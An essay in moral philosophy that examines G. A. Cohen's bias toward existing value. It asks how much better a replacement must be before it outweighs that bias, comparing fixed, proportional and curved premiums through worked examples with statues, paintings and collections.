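# How much better a replacement must be to outweigh the bias toward existing value

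## Cohen's bias toward existing value and the strength he left open

Value conservatism is the view in moral philosophy that people have a distinctive reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat more valuable. Its best-known defender is G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), an Oxford political philosopher known for his work on Marx and equality. Cohen was a socialist and opposed the British Conservative Party all his life. His small-c conservatism applies to works of art, institutions and people.

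Michael Otsuka, who edited Cohen's papers after his death, reports in his *Editor's Preface* (2012) that Cohen set out his case for the bias toward existing value in response to a proposal that his college, All Souls, accept outside money. A draft was circulating by November 2007. Cohen sent off the finished paper in March 2009, the year he died, and it was published in two versions. The 2011 version, in a volume of essays for the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, uses a fictional liberal arts college as its example, because others had persuaded Cohen that readers would mock a defence of All Souls by one of its own fellows. For the 2012 version, in Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Otsuka put All Souls back and restored a short section on identity and tradition that Cohen had cut along with the references to the college.

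### The thesis

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" that persists even when the replacement on offer has greater value. By "bias" he means a disposition that a reasonable person ought to have, though the word usually refers to a mistake. Psychologists, for example, use "status quo bias" for the tendency to prefer an existing arrangement merely because one is used to it. Cohen denies in a footnote that philosophical work on that error counts against him.

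In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader points out that Cohen was happy to extend the bias toward existing value to future things, so long as they will exist whatever we choose. The bias therefore already covers a cathedral that will certainly stand in fifty years, but not things that will exist only if we decide to make room for them. Replacement, in this debate, means destroying an existing valuable thing, or letting it lapse, so that another can exist in its place.

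Most of the argument depends on two more terms. A thing has final value, which Cohen calls "intrinsic value", when it is valuable for its own sake and not merely as a means to something else. A great painting plausibly has a good deal of final value, while a banknote has none. The bearer of value is the particular thing that has the value, such as a statue or a person. Two equally beautiful statues are still two bearers.

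If someone happily swaps a fine statue for one that is only somewhat better, Cohen's diagnosis is that she treated the first as a vessel, a container of beauty that she could discard once a slightly fuller one turned up. Another version of the example uses a Tintoretto and a slightly better Picasso. Cohen supports the diagnosis with an observation about language. A buyer can sensibly say that she will value her new picture until something better comes along. If she says that she will *cherish* it until then, she may be predicting her own behaviour correctly, but she has not decided to cherish it.

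Cohen then argues that whatever has final value deserves cherishing, and that nobody regards a thing as deserving this if they see no reason to regret its destruction as such. People who care only about amounts of value never have such a reason. They regret a fall in the total, and the total does not fall if a replacement of equal or greater value arrives. Cohen concludes that anyone who takes final value seriously must also care about the things that have it, and that this makes a bias toward the existing ones right. A critic can deny the first premise, that everything with final value deserves cherishing. Perhaps only things to which someone has a personal attachment do.

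Cohen offers three grounds for the bias. Most of the paper concerns the first, particular value, which is that a person can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it. The second is personal value, which a thing has for someone because of its special relation to her, as a worn family table might. The third is accepting the given, which means that we should take some things as they come, since not everything can or should be shaped to our aims. Later philosophers have proposed rival justifications, and Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, combines all three of Cohen's grounds into a single account of psychological attachment.

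### The quarrel with maximising

Suppose the statue has a value of 100 on some scale and its possible replacement 105. Maximising consequentialism is the theory that the right act is whichever brings about the most value; its most familiar form is utilitarianism, which counts only welfare. A maximising consequentialist who thinks beauty has final value must make the exchange, provided the swap itself loses no value. Cohen would keep the statue, leaving the world with five units less value than it could have had. He acknowledged this, calling conservatism an "expensive taste" because conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have ..." The term "expensive taste" comes from debates about equality, where it means a preference that costs more than most to satisfy.

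Cohen objected that, for the maximiser, statues, colleges and people "matter only because of the value that they bear", and so are in a deep sense dispensable. This complaint is narrower than the familiar one that utilitarians will sacrifice one person for the sake of others. When a curator can carry only one of two paintings out of a burning gallery, the bias protects both because both exist, and she can save the better one without treating either as a mere container of value. Cohen's objection applies when someone sacrifices an existing thing for something that does not yet exist and need never exist.

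Maximisers can account for many of Cohen's cases. If Bob loves his Tintoretto, destroying it makes him worse off, and a utilitarian will count that against replacing it without assuming a bias toward existing value. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) sets out a broader reply, that a thing can have final value because of facts outside it, such as its historical significance. An old statue with a rich past may then be worth more than a prettier new one, in which case the maximiser will keep it too. The paper grants that people may still feel a stronger reason to preserve certain valuable things, especially historic ones, than to bring valuable things about.

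These replies show what a fair test case for measuring the bias looks like. The figures of 100 and 105 must already include the statue's age, its history and the pleasure its owner takes in it. Cohen's thesis is that there is reason to keep the statue even then, and even if nobody is attached to it. Someone who feels that no modern building could replace a beloved old one may be responding to its history and their affection for it, and very little to the bias.

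### The limits Cohen set

Cohen wrote that the conservative propensity is not to destroy and therefore not to replace a valuable thing, "even (within limits) by something more valuable". The words "within limits" leave room for some replacements. Without them, a pleasant cottage could block a hospital for ever. The existence of a valuable thing therefore gives us a pro tanto reason to keep it, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Bader accordingly calls the bias "non-absolute" and expresses the limit as a formula in which the replacement's advantage must exceed some extra weight belonging to the existing thing.

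Cohen's examples cover only small improvements. The rival statue is somewhat better and the Picasso slightly better, and in such cases he favors keeping the existing thing. He gives no example of a replacement just good enough to justify the loss.

Other remarks in the published paper bear less directly on the bias's strength. Quigley points to Cohen's claim that "everyone who is sane" has the conservative disposition in some measure, and to his view that an attitude of universal mastery, which takes nothing at all as given, is "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". Both remarks concern a person's whole outlook, and they count against treating everything as open to improvement, and so against having no bias at all. They are compatible with keeping most of what one has but trading a statue for one that is a tenth better, and also with holding out for one ten times better. The "expensive taste"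 remark is no more exact, since it implies that the bias involves giving up some value but not how much. Cohen also wrote that in a reworking of the paper he would relax the emphasis on particular valuable things that now exist, but that concerns which things the bias covers, not how strong it is.

Cohen's limit fits somewhat uneasily with his argument from cherishing. "I shall cherish this until something *vastly* better comes along" sounds hardly more like a decision to cherish than the version he mocked. If cherishing a thing excludes any willingness to trade it for something better, then how much better the replacement is should make no difference, and the words "within limits" look like a concession to common sense that the argument does not support. Cohen can answer that the statue's owner shows she does not cherish it by swapping it "happily", without regret. Someone who gives up a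 cherished thing for an enormous gain, and is sorry to lose it, has not treated it as a mere container of value.

That answer saves the limit, but it makes the argument much less informative about the strength of the bias. The premises require only that we have some reason to regret the loss of a valuable thing as such, and a person can regret a loss that she was right to bring about. One could accept every premise and still think the owner should trade her 100-point statue for the 105-point one, provided she does so with regret. The conclusion that she should keep it follows only if her regret corresponds to a reason strong enough to outweigh five points, and the argument doesn't establish how strong that reason is.

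### Ingredients and proportions

In the 2007 draft, then titled *A Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen openly left the strength of the bias unspecified, telling readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. He explained that philosophers like him want to know which distinct things are worth considering, and care more about "what ingredients should go into the cake than about the proportions". He contrasted political philosophers with political theorists, who are more concerned with the practical and the here and now.

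The passage drew an immediate objection from Harry Brighouse (2007), a political philosopher. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, he warmly recommended the paper but disagreed with this one preliminary remark. He accepted that philosophers as such do not settle what anyone should do in practice, all things considered, because that also takes an understanding of institutions and informed predictions about the effects of various policies, which require social science. But he thought that how much one value matters relative to another is plainly a philosophical question. In the discussion under the post, he went further and described weighing values as what most of political philosophy is really about.

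Others in the thread continued the cooking analogy. The political theorist Colin Farrelly offered two recipes for pumpkin soup, one that gave quantities for everything and one that gave great detail about the correct type of salt but was vague about the pumpkin. Chris Armstrong answered that a recipe depends on stable conditions and that societies vary too much for one. He suggested that a theorist should provide at most a list of ingredients, with a more or less detailed account of the priorities among them.

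Thomas Hurka, a moral philosopher whose comments Cohen drew on in the paper, gave the most useful reply. He thought Cohen had confused the claim that philosophers take no interest in how values weigh against each other with the claim that they take no interest in *exactly* how they do. Hurka judged the first claim false as a description of the profession, since philosophers have written at length on how equality weighs against utility, or virtue against pleasure. He was willing to grant the second, which he also recast as a claim about ability. He thought philosophers may be better than other people at spotting a consideration that everyone has been using without noticing, as he took Cohen to have done. They may also be better at formulating the abstract possibilities for how values compare, and perhaps even at choosing between some of them. He allowed that they can rule out absurd mixtures,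 such as the 99% sugar cake an earlier commenter had asked for. But they may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons, and may be worse, because such judgements depend on a sensitivity to context that philosophical training does not supply and might even dull.

Brighouse and Hurka were writing in a blog thread in the week of Thanksgiving, and neither was offering a worked-out theory. Still, their positions are more compatible than they first appear. Brighouse wants as much precision about weights as possible, and Hurka doubts how much philosophy can give, but his doubt applies only to exact comparisons. He thought philosophers were good at abstract questions, which include whether the bias is the same size for every existing thing or grows with the thing's value, and whether a candidate weight leads to results as silly as the sugar cake. Exactly how much better a new statue must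 be than an old one to replace it may have no philosophical answer.

The gap remained when the paper appeared. Bader, discussing the 2012 version, still lists among the matters to be addressed whether the bias depends on the existing object's value and, if so, how. A reader who accepts everything Cohen wrote could conclude that All Souls should turn down almost any improvement that would change its character, or that it should let its existing form decide only near-ties. Cohen's own case requires a bias between these extremes, but he did not say what form it takes or how large it is.

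## What the premium on existing things measures

Bader's formula turns Cohen's phrase "within limits" into arithmetic. Let x be the value of an existing thing and y the value of its possible replacement, leaving the bias out of both figures. Then y should replace x only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x), read "delta of x", is the premium, the extra weight that the bias gives to the existing thing beyond its own value. Suppose a town owns a statue worth 10, the premium on it is 3, and a sculptor offers to melt it down and cast a new one from the metal. If the new statue would be worth 12, the gain is 2 and the town should keep what it has. If it would be worth 14, the gain is 4 and the bias no longer stands in the way. At exactly 13 the gain only equals the premium, so the replacement must be worth more than 13. A maximiser sets the premium at zero and accepts anything above 10.

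The premium also limits the value the town can give up for Cohen's "expensive taste" to 3 points in any single choice of this kind.

Bader distinguishes two readings of those 3 points. On the value reading, the old statue has 3 extra points of value because it exists, so the world loses 13 when the sculptor melts it. On the duty reading, the statue is worth only 10, and the 3 measures how strongly a proper response to its value favours keeping it. Bader thinks Cohen intended the value reading, partly because Cohen wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, instead takes literally Cohen's claim that our reasons to preserve valuable things are not simply reasons to promote value.

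On the value reading, the premium seems to cancel out. If existing adds 3 points to a statue, the new one will presumably also gain about 3 once it stands on the plinth. A town that counts this gain will compare 13 for the old statue with 12 + 3 = 15 for the new one and choose the new one, so the bias disappears. Bader considers a reply on Cohen's behalf, that the new statue's premium does not count because it depends on the town's own choice. This reply gives the formula as written, with a premium on one side only, but it needs its own defence. The duty reading gives the same result more easily, since it is natural to think the town owes nothing yet to a statue that may never exist. Bader finds the duty reading more promising. On both readings, Δ(x) is the gain that a replacement has to exceed.

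### Units, zeros and rankings

Because a good enough replacement can outweigh the premium, Bader also concludes that the premium and the replacement's advantage must be commensurable. Otherwise there would be no answer to whether a gain of 4 is enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two senses of "incommensurable." Some philosophers apply the word when we can rank two things but cannot say how much better one is. Oatmeal, for example, might clearly be a better breakfast than cereal, but not by any particular amount. Others, including the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, reserve it for things that we cannot even rank. Cohen's limit requires only a ranking. Someone who lets a hospital replace a cottage must judge that the case for the hospital is stronger, but she doesn't need to know how much stronger. The formula also requires a cardinal scale,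 on which the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful as well as their order, because it subtracts one value from another and compares the result with a third quantity.

Temperature shows why even this may not be enough. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the gap between 20 and 30, but a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because the zero is a convention (the freezing point of water). If the value of statues is measured on a scale like Celsius, we can choose any unit and any zero, and a sensible rule should give the same result whatever we choose. The table below applies two rules, a fixed margin of 3 points and a proportional premium of 30 per cent, to an old statue worth 10 and a new one worth 15.

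| Scale | Old statue | New statue | Value to exceed, fixed margin | Value to exceed, 30 per cent premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 15 | 13 (replace) | 13 (replace) |
| Every value doubled | 20 | 30 | 26 (replace) | 26 (replace) |
| 50 added to every value | 60 | 65 | 63 (replace) | 78 (keep) |

The fixed margin leads to the same decision on all three scales, as long as we convert the margin along with the values, so that 3 points become 6 when every value doubles. The margin needs a unit, but a town could set one without numbers. It could choose two familiar works and require the new statue to exceed the old one in value by more than the better work exceeds the worse.

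The doubling does not affect the proportional premium, since 30 per cent is 30 per cent in any unit. But adding 50 to every value changes whether the premium favours replacement, although nothing about the statues has changed. "30 per cent better" has no meaning without a fixed zero point. The natural candidate is the value of a thing that is no better to have than to lack. This may be easy enough to imagine for a statue, since a sufficiently bad sculpture is just a lump of metal. It is much harder to say what a college or a human life of zero value would be like.

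Lexical priority doesn't require a scale with a unit or a zero. It works like alphabetical order, in which every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B. We rank classes of considerations and use a lower class only to settle ties in a higher one. The philosopher James Griffin called an extreme relation of this kind "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trumping is compatible with measuring both values on cardinal scales, so we can't infer lexical priority from a lack of numbers or rule it out because we have them.

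Someone who can only rank things can still have a limited bias toward existing ones. For each existing thing, she can name the least good replacement she would accept as a benchmark and refuse everything that ranks below it. This takes no arithmetic, but it gives her no general rule. Her benchmark for the statue doesn't help her set one for the college, whereas a fixed margin or percentage would settle both. She also cannot express Bader's open question of whether the premium should depend on the thing's value.

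### Removing the ordinary reasons to keep things

People keep what they have for many reasons that involve no premium, and Nebel lists several. Switching has transition costs, which are a good reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system even if that system is better. The alternative may be uncertain, as when a satisfied owner of Apple computers prefers not to find out what a PC would be like. A cyclist may also sensibly take the same route every day because working out the best one each morning isn't worth the effort.

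A maximiser can accept all of these. Suppose the new statue would be worth 14 but installing it costs 5. The town would end up with 9 instead of 10, so it should decline even without a bias. Or suppose the sculptor is unreliable, and the new statue is equally likely to be worth 16 or 2. Its expected value is then 9, and again the town should decline. Doubt about whether AI successors would have any value also lowers the expected value of the replacement, without adding to the premium on what exists. If we estimate Δ(x) from people's actual refusals without first subtracting such costs and risks, we will overestimate the premium.

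Nebel gives an example without transition costs. A genie offers the British Parliament a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. The genie will reverse the road signs, and every driver will wake up with vivid memories of having always driven on the right. The only people who drive on the wrong side will be those who would have made the equivalent mistake anyway. Nebel expects that many people would see no remaining reason for Parliament to prefer the left. He uses the case to argue against the claim that a preference for the status quo is irrational because the status quo came about arbitrarily. But the same method can be used to find the premium, which is whatever reason to keep the existing thing remains once transition costs are removed.

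No reason remains to keep driving on the left, and Cohen can agree, because driving on the left has no final value and so his bias doesn't apply to it. The town's statue is a better test. Even if the same genie cast the new statue free of charge, guaranteed its quality, and spared everyone the time spent thinking about it, Cohen's thesis is that there would still be a reason to keep the old one.

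The genie can also change the townspeople's memories, as it did with the drivers, so that nobody misses the old statue. Cohen's premium should survive this change, but Quigley's account is based on attachment, particularly the pain of severing it. That pain looks much like a transition cost, and the genie can remove it by rewriting memories. Quigley also thinks the disposition to become attached is worth having, because a person who is always ready to upgrade will struggle to be content, but this too is a benefit to the people concerned.

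In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien argues that judgements about Cohen's own examples do not favour his thesis, because rival views can accommodate them, and offers a case called Mirrored Histories as a better test. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Time is endless in both directions, so the thing does not exist for longer in either history, and there is no replacement to compare it with. The only relevant difference is that one history contains a destruction. Anyone who prefers the history without it, and has no personal stake, seems to give weight to preserving the thing as such.

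Quigley accepts that the case isolates a pure intuition in Cohen's favour, but doubts that this intuition explains the strength of ordinary conservative feeling. Despite Cohen's remark about sanity, Quigley is not sure that we should question the sanity of someone who sees no moral difference between the two histories and cares only about how long the thing exists. If his doubt about the intuition is justified, most of what people feel when a developer threatens an old building comes from attachment, cost and caution, and the premium that remains could be quite small. The case doesn't show how large the premium is, because a preference between otherwise equal histories shows only that it is greater than zero.

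### When neither thing is better

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the new thing is better than the old, which is hard to establish in many real cases. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* compares a historic building with a convenient modern office block of equal value, and suggests that we may have stronger reason to keep the historic one. If so, we could plausibly still have stronger reason to keep it if the office block were better by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 of a unit. A maximiser can reply, as with the old statue, that people who judge this way really think the historic building is more valuable. Another possibility is that they regard neither building as better.

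The argument for taking that possibility seriously is the small-improvement argument. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) uses it to question the assumption that, of two comparable things, one must be better than the other or they must be equally good. One of her examples compares a career in accounting with a career in skydiving. Suppose that, for some particular person, neither career is better than the other. If they were equally good, a small increase in the accountant's salary would make accounting better than skydiving, because the improved accounting career is certainly better than the original. But such a small increase doesn't seem to make accounting the better career, so the two careers were not equally good either.

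Raz calls such pairs incomparable. Chang thinks they can still be comparable, by a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". On either view, a small improvement to one thing need not make it better than the other.

Now suppose that the town's old statue is a marble saint, that the sculptor proposes an abstract bronze, and that neither is better. The sculptor then improves the bronze slightly, and the town still refuses. The town is only declining to swap its statue for something that is still no better, though the refusal looks like bias toward the marble. Cohen's own example, a Tintoretto and a slightly better Picasso, may have the same problem. The two painters worked in very different styles some four centuries apart, and a reader who hesitates over the swap may not believe that "slightly better" makes sense there.

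Some philosophers doubt that such gaps in our rankings exist. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument for them fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better", "worse" and "equally good". In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend a stronger claim, that of any two things that are valuable to some degree, one is at least as valuable as the other. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to those of their arguments that assume a good thing is always better than one that is not good. Even if there are no such gaps, we could not read the size of the bias from the town's refusal. If it is merely vague whether the bronze is better, the refusal still needs no bias to explain it. If there is always a fact about which statue is better, the town may be unable to discover it, and its refusal may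 reflect the ordinary uncertainty that the genie was supposed to remove.

The economist Michael Mandler uses gaps of this kind to explain status quo bias. In experiments, people are more likely to choose an option when the experimenter presents it as the one they already have. Behavioural economists usually suppose that a person's preferences change with what she owns. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several different people, and makes it impossible to judge whether her decisions leave her better or worse off. He proposes that her preferences stay the same but are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

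A person with incomplete preferences has a good reason to keep what she has. Suppose the town cannot rank the marble against the bronze and agrees to a swap. Later someone offers to exchange the bronze for the original marble, which has since lost its nose. The town can't rank these either, so it agrees again and ends up with a damaged version of what it started with. It can prevent this by keeping what it has unless someone offers something clearly better. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people who follow this policy will show several patterns that behavioural economists had counted as irrational, including the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it.

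In a model by the economist Gerasimou (2015), a single incomplete set of preferences produces both status quo bias and a tendency to put off choosing. When the preferences become complete, the model reduces to ordinary rational choice, so someone who can rank every option has no bias toward what she has. Cohen's conservative, by contrast, can rank the options, sees that the new statue is better, and still keeps the old one.

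Nebel remarks that Mandler's justification is "very different" from his own, because it appeals to the good effects of a policy of staying put. The policy protects whoever follows it from a bad series of trades. It doesn't assume that the statue deserves to be kept, and a town that knew it would face only one offer would have no reason to refuse the bronze. Incomparability by itself permits the town either to keep the marble or to swap it. On Cohen's view, the town has a positive reason to keep the marble, and it mistreats the statue if it swaps happily.

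The best cases for telling these explanations apart are therefore ones in which the replacement is of the same kind as the original and clearly better. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines replacing a pleasant sensation, which plausibly has final value, with one that feels slightly better. Nearly everyone would take the better one at once, so the premium here appears to be zero. This counts against Cohen and is what we should expect if reluctance comes from difficulty in comparing. The story of Job, however, supports Cohen. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and afterwards gives him ten more children. Even if the second family is as good as the first in every way, or better, Job still has reason to wish he had never lost the first, whereas incomparability would only permit him to feel this way. Nebel admits that the case involves love, and so is closer to what Cohen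 called personal value than to the value of a statue nobody is attached to.

Incomparability also creates a problem for the bias itself. If the marble and the bronze are incomparable, and the premium is a small addition to the case for keeping the marble, then by the small-improvement argument the premium need not make keeping it the better choice, just as a small rise in salary need not settle the choice between accounting and skydiving. A modest premium would then make no difference in the very cases where people find it hardest to decide. Cohen could reply that a reason to keep the marble breaks ties rather than adding to the marble's value, which is easier to defend on the duty reading than on the value reading. But incomparable options are not tied, so he would need a further argument that what breaks a tie also settles a choice between incomparable options.

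The two explanations can be true together, and in that case refusals will overstate the premium. Suppose the sculptor improves the bronze in equal steps, and the town can first see that it is better than the marble at the seventh. An unbiased town would refuse the first six versions and accept the seventh. If the town holds out until the tenth, only its refusals of the seventh, eighth and ninth are evidence of a premium. The range of improvements over which two things remain unranked may also be wide. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions of the argument that rely on huge rather than slight improvements. If some pairs stay unranked even then, a town could refuse a hugely improved bronze without any bias toward its marble.

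## A fixed margin or a proportional premium

Bader frames his open question about the premium in terms of functions that take a thing's value and return the size of its premium. The simplest is a fixed margin, which is the same for everything, while a proportional premium is a constant fraction of the thing's value. Bader also considers curved functions. A premium is strictly convex if each further unit of value adds more to it than the previous unit did, and strictly concave if each adds less.

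The table below shows the value that a replacement has to exceed for three existing things, under one rule of each kind. The convex example squares the thing's value and divides by 10, and the concave example takes the square root.

| Premium | Thing worth 1 | Thing worth 10 | Thing worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 3 | 4 | 13 | 1,003 |
| 30 per cent | 1.3 | 13 | 1,300 |
| Convex (square, divided by 10) | 1.1 | 20 | 101,000 |
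| Concave (square root) | 2 | 13.2 | 1,031.6 |

A fixed margin of 3 and a premium of 30 per cent give the same answer for the statue worth 10, so the town's decision about that statue doesn't help us choose between them. Suppose instead that a garden ornament is worth 1 and a cathedral 1,000. With the fixed margin, a replacement for the ornament has to be more than four times as good, while a new cathedral has to be only a little over 0.3 per cent better. Someone who finds Cohen's view attractive will probably expect the cathedral to have at least as much protection as the ornament. If the town raises the margin to 300, so that a new cathedral has to be more than 30 per cent better, a new ornament has to be worth more than 301.

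There is still an argument for the fixed margin, which limits the town's sacrifice to 3 units in either case. Three units of the cathedral's value are worth as much as three ornaments, so if the premium is what the town gives up to respect a particular thing, perhaps it should give up the same amount for everything. With the 30 per cent premium, the town may have to pass up a gain of 300 to keep the cathedral, so Cohen's "expensive taste" requires the largest sacrifices for the most valuable things. The concave rule is a compromise, since the town would give up at most about 32 for the cathedral and could still replace the ornament with one slightly more than twice as good. The convex rule is closer to a veto on replacing great things, because a new cathedral would have to be 101 times as good as the old one.

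The fixed margin is harder to defend for values near zero. A replacement for an ornament worth 0.01 must be 301 times as good, but an ornament worth nothing has no final value and so no premium. A proportional premium avoids this jump because it shrinks with the value.

Bader also considers existing things that are bad. If the fixed margin applied to everything that exists, an eyesore worth −2 would count as 1, and the town would have a reason to keep it rather than clear the site. The margin therefore has to stop at zero. A 30 per cent premium extends naturally to bad things as a bias against them, so that an eyesore worth −10 counts as −13. But a new eyesore worth −12 would then look like an improvement, because the bias does not adjust the value of things that do not exist yet. Bader thinks that a conservative who avoids this result by limiting the bias to good things should explain why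 it does not also apply to bad ones.

Another of Bader's cases favours the fixed margin. In it, a particular new statue will replace the old one whatever the town does. Cohen's bias applies to both statues, since it extends to things that will exist regardless, and Bader concludes that the bias gives us no reason to regret losing the old statue, provided the two premiums are equal. A fixed margin guarantees that they are. With a proportional premium, an old statue worth 10 might have a premium of 3 and a new one worth 20 a premium of 6, and Bader remarks that in such a case we should be grateful for the replacement. Gratitude for a larger premium is hard to reconcile with cherishing the old statue, because it treats that statue's premium as an amount that a better statue can simply increase.

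### Ten statues or one collection

With a fixed margin, the town also has to decide whether to count its possessions separately or together. Suppose its park contains ten statues worth 10 each, and the sculptor offers to melt them all down and cast ten new ones worth 11 each, for a total gain of 10. If each statue carries a margin of 3, the margins total 30 and the town should decline. If the collection counts as one existing thing, it carries a single margin of 3 and the town should accept. A 30 per cent premium comes to 30 whether it applies to each statue or to the collection, so the town should decline in both cases.

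It is hard to say which count is correct. People cherish both statues and collections, and Cohen's example was a college, which contains buildings, books, customs and fellows. A librarian protecting a library could claim a margin for every volume, and a developer could describe a whole street as one thing to claim only one margin. If the town counts the collection as well as the ten statues, it gets 33, and it could also count every pair. The argument from cherishing doesn't settle the matter, because it applies to anything that has final value. The problem is least serious for people, because ten people are still ten however we group them.

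Curved premiums have the same problem. Under the convex rule, the premium is 10 for each of the ten statues, or 100 in all, but 1,000 for the collection. Under the concave rule, it totals about 32 for the statues and is 10 for the collection. Counting the same things as more separate items therefore raises the total premium under a concave or fixed rule and lowers it under a convex rule of this kind.

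Only a proportional premium avoids the problem completely. Suppose the premium on a whole always equals the sum of the premiums on its parts, and that a thing worth 10 has a premium of 3. Ten such things have a total premium of 30, so a thing worth 100 must also have a premium of 30. If we divide a thing worth 10 into ten equal parts, each part is worth 1 and must have a premium of 0.3. The same reasoning fixes the premium at 30 per cent for every value we can reach by multiplying and dividing in this way. The premium must also be 30 per cent for the values in between, because premiums are never negative and so never fall as value rises.

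The proof assumes that the values themselves add up. A complete set may be worth more than its members separately, say 120 instead of 100, and then the 30 per cent premium on the set is 36 instead of 30. This doesn't bring back the counting problem, since the extra 6 reflects value that the set adds. But the town must still avoid counting the same value twice. If the collection were worth 100 and the town applied the premium to each statue and then again to the whole, the total premium would be 60.

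The proof also assumes that the premium depends only on the thing's value. Nebel's example of a pleasant sensation suggests otherwise, since the sensation seems to carry no premium, while a statue of the same value might. If the fraction is 30 per cent for statues and zero for sensations, Bader's function needs the kind of thing as an input as well as its value, and the premium for a mixed collection has to be calculated separately for each kind.

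### Which existing things to save

The shape of the premium also matters when nobody proposes to replace anything. Bader points out that a non-linear premium gives conservatism a further drawback, because it can lead us to save the less valuable of two groups of existing things. For example, the curator in the burning gallery might be able to save either one painting or a set of three smaller ones, each worth 4. The single painting is worth 10 in one version of the case and 14 in another. The table gives the value of each option with the premium included.

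| Premium | One worth 10, or three worth 4 | One worth 14, or three worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 or 12 (save the three) | 14 or 12 (save the one) |
| Fixed margin of 3 | 13 or 21 (save the three) | 17 or 21 (save the three) |
| 30 per cent | 13 or 15.6 (save the three) | 18.2 or 15.6 (save the one) |
| Convex | 20 or 16.8 (save the one) | 33.6 or 16.8 (save the one) |
| Concave | 13.2 or 18 (save the three) | 17.7 or 18 (save the three) |

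A maximiser and someone with a proportional premium always save the same paintings, since multiplying every value by 1.3 cannot change which total is larger. With the fixed margin, the curator saves three minor paintings worth 12 in total and lets one worth 14 burn, because the margin is added once for each painting. With the convex premium, she saves one painting worth 10 and lets lesser paintings worth 12 in total burn. Bader's general result is that a strictly convex premium favours a few things of great value over many lesser ones with a larger total, and a concave or fixed premium does the opposite.

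For convex premiums, the result holds only if the premium falls to zero as the value does. If we add a fixed 3 to the convex rule, the painting worth 10 counts as 23 and the three worth 4 each count as 25.8 together, so the curator saves the three. Strictly, the result depends on departures from proportionality, whether or not the rule is curved.

A convex premium also causes trouble when the groups are the same size. Suppose the curator can save either a pair worth 9 and 1 or a pair worth 6 and 5. The first pair has the smaller total, 10 against 11, but with the premium it counts as 18.2 against 17.1.

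Whether such results are objectionable depends on what we want from the bias. All the paintings in the gallery already exist, so one might expect Cohen's bias to make no difference to a choice between them, which would favour a proportional premium. But Bader reads Cohen as allowing that the bias can affect the choice between preserving different existing things. If Bader is right, Cohen's premium either wasn't proportional or depended on something besides a thing's value.

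### Scheffler's multiplier

Moral philosophers have worked out a limited bias in most detail in debates about whether consequentialism demands too much sacrifice. *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (Scheffler 1982) proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits each person to give her own interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. An essay added to the revised edition expresses this extra weight as a multiplier, M. A person may do what she prefers unless some better alternative would spare others a loss more than M times as great as the loss to her. If M is 10, she may keep a benefit of 1 for herself when she could have given others 10, but not when she could have given them 11.

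Scheffler multiplies the agent's loss by M before comparing it with the loss to others. Someone with a proportional premium of 30 per cent likewise multiplies the value of the old statue by 1.3 before comparing it with the value of the new one. The same weight applies to partial damage. If cleaning a fresco would destroy old paint worth 2 and uncover work worth 2.5, the weighted loss of 2.6 exceeds the gain, so the restorer should leave the fresco alone.

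Scheffler didn't give a value for M. In a footnote, he says that any satisfactory version would have to address questions such as how much extra weight people may give their own interests and whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require. He later called the suggestion of mathematical precision "wholly artificial", but maintained that common-sense morality seems committed to at least some rough weightings. This is close to Hurka's position in the exchange over Cohen's cake.

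Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), found the original statement of the prerogative garbled and restated it with the multiplier. He objected that the prerogative accounts for the size of a loss to others but not for whether the agent causes it. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough to justify keeping the money, it is apparently also large enough to justify killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replied that the cases differ because the murderer risks prison and self-loathing, while someone who keeps his savings does not. He added that a general practice of killing for profit would be far worse for everyone than a general reluctance to give money away. He also considered a version of the prerogative that excludes harming others for one's own less than optimal ends.

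Kagan's method of argument applies to Cohen's bias, even though the bias doesn't license anyone to harm others for gain. Suppose the town decides that the premium on its statue must be large enough to rule out melting it down for a new one worth 18. Then frost cracks the statue, and repairing it would cost as much as a new statue worth 18. The same premium requires the town to repair the old statue rather than buy the new one. Many people who would object to the melting would let the cracked statue go. According to Bader, Cohen accepted that conservatism sometimes requires us to preserve things, not just avoid destroying them. He could therefore accept that the town must make the repair, but a defender who thinks the duty to repair is weaker than the duty not to melt needs two premiums.

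Kagan's other main objection is to Scheffler's rationale. Scheffler argued that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial weight, and that a moral theory can reasonably reflect this by not always requiring them to do what is best. Kagan asked why that would be a rational response to the way people care. He added that only egoism would give the personal point of view real independence, so a limited prerogative needs an argument for granting only part of that independence. Cohen's "within limits" needs the same kind of argument, because the argument from cherishing gives a reason against replacement but doesn't establish how far that reason extends.

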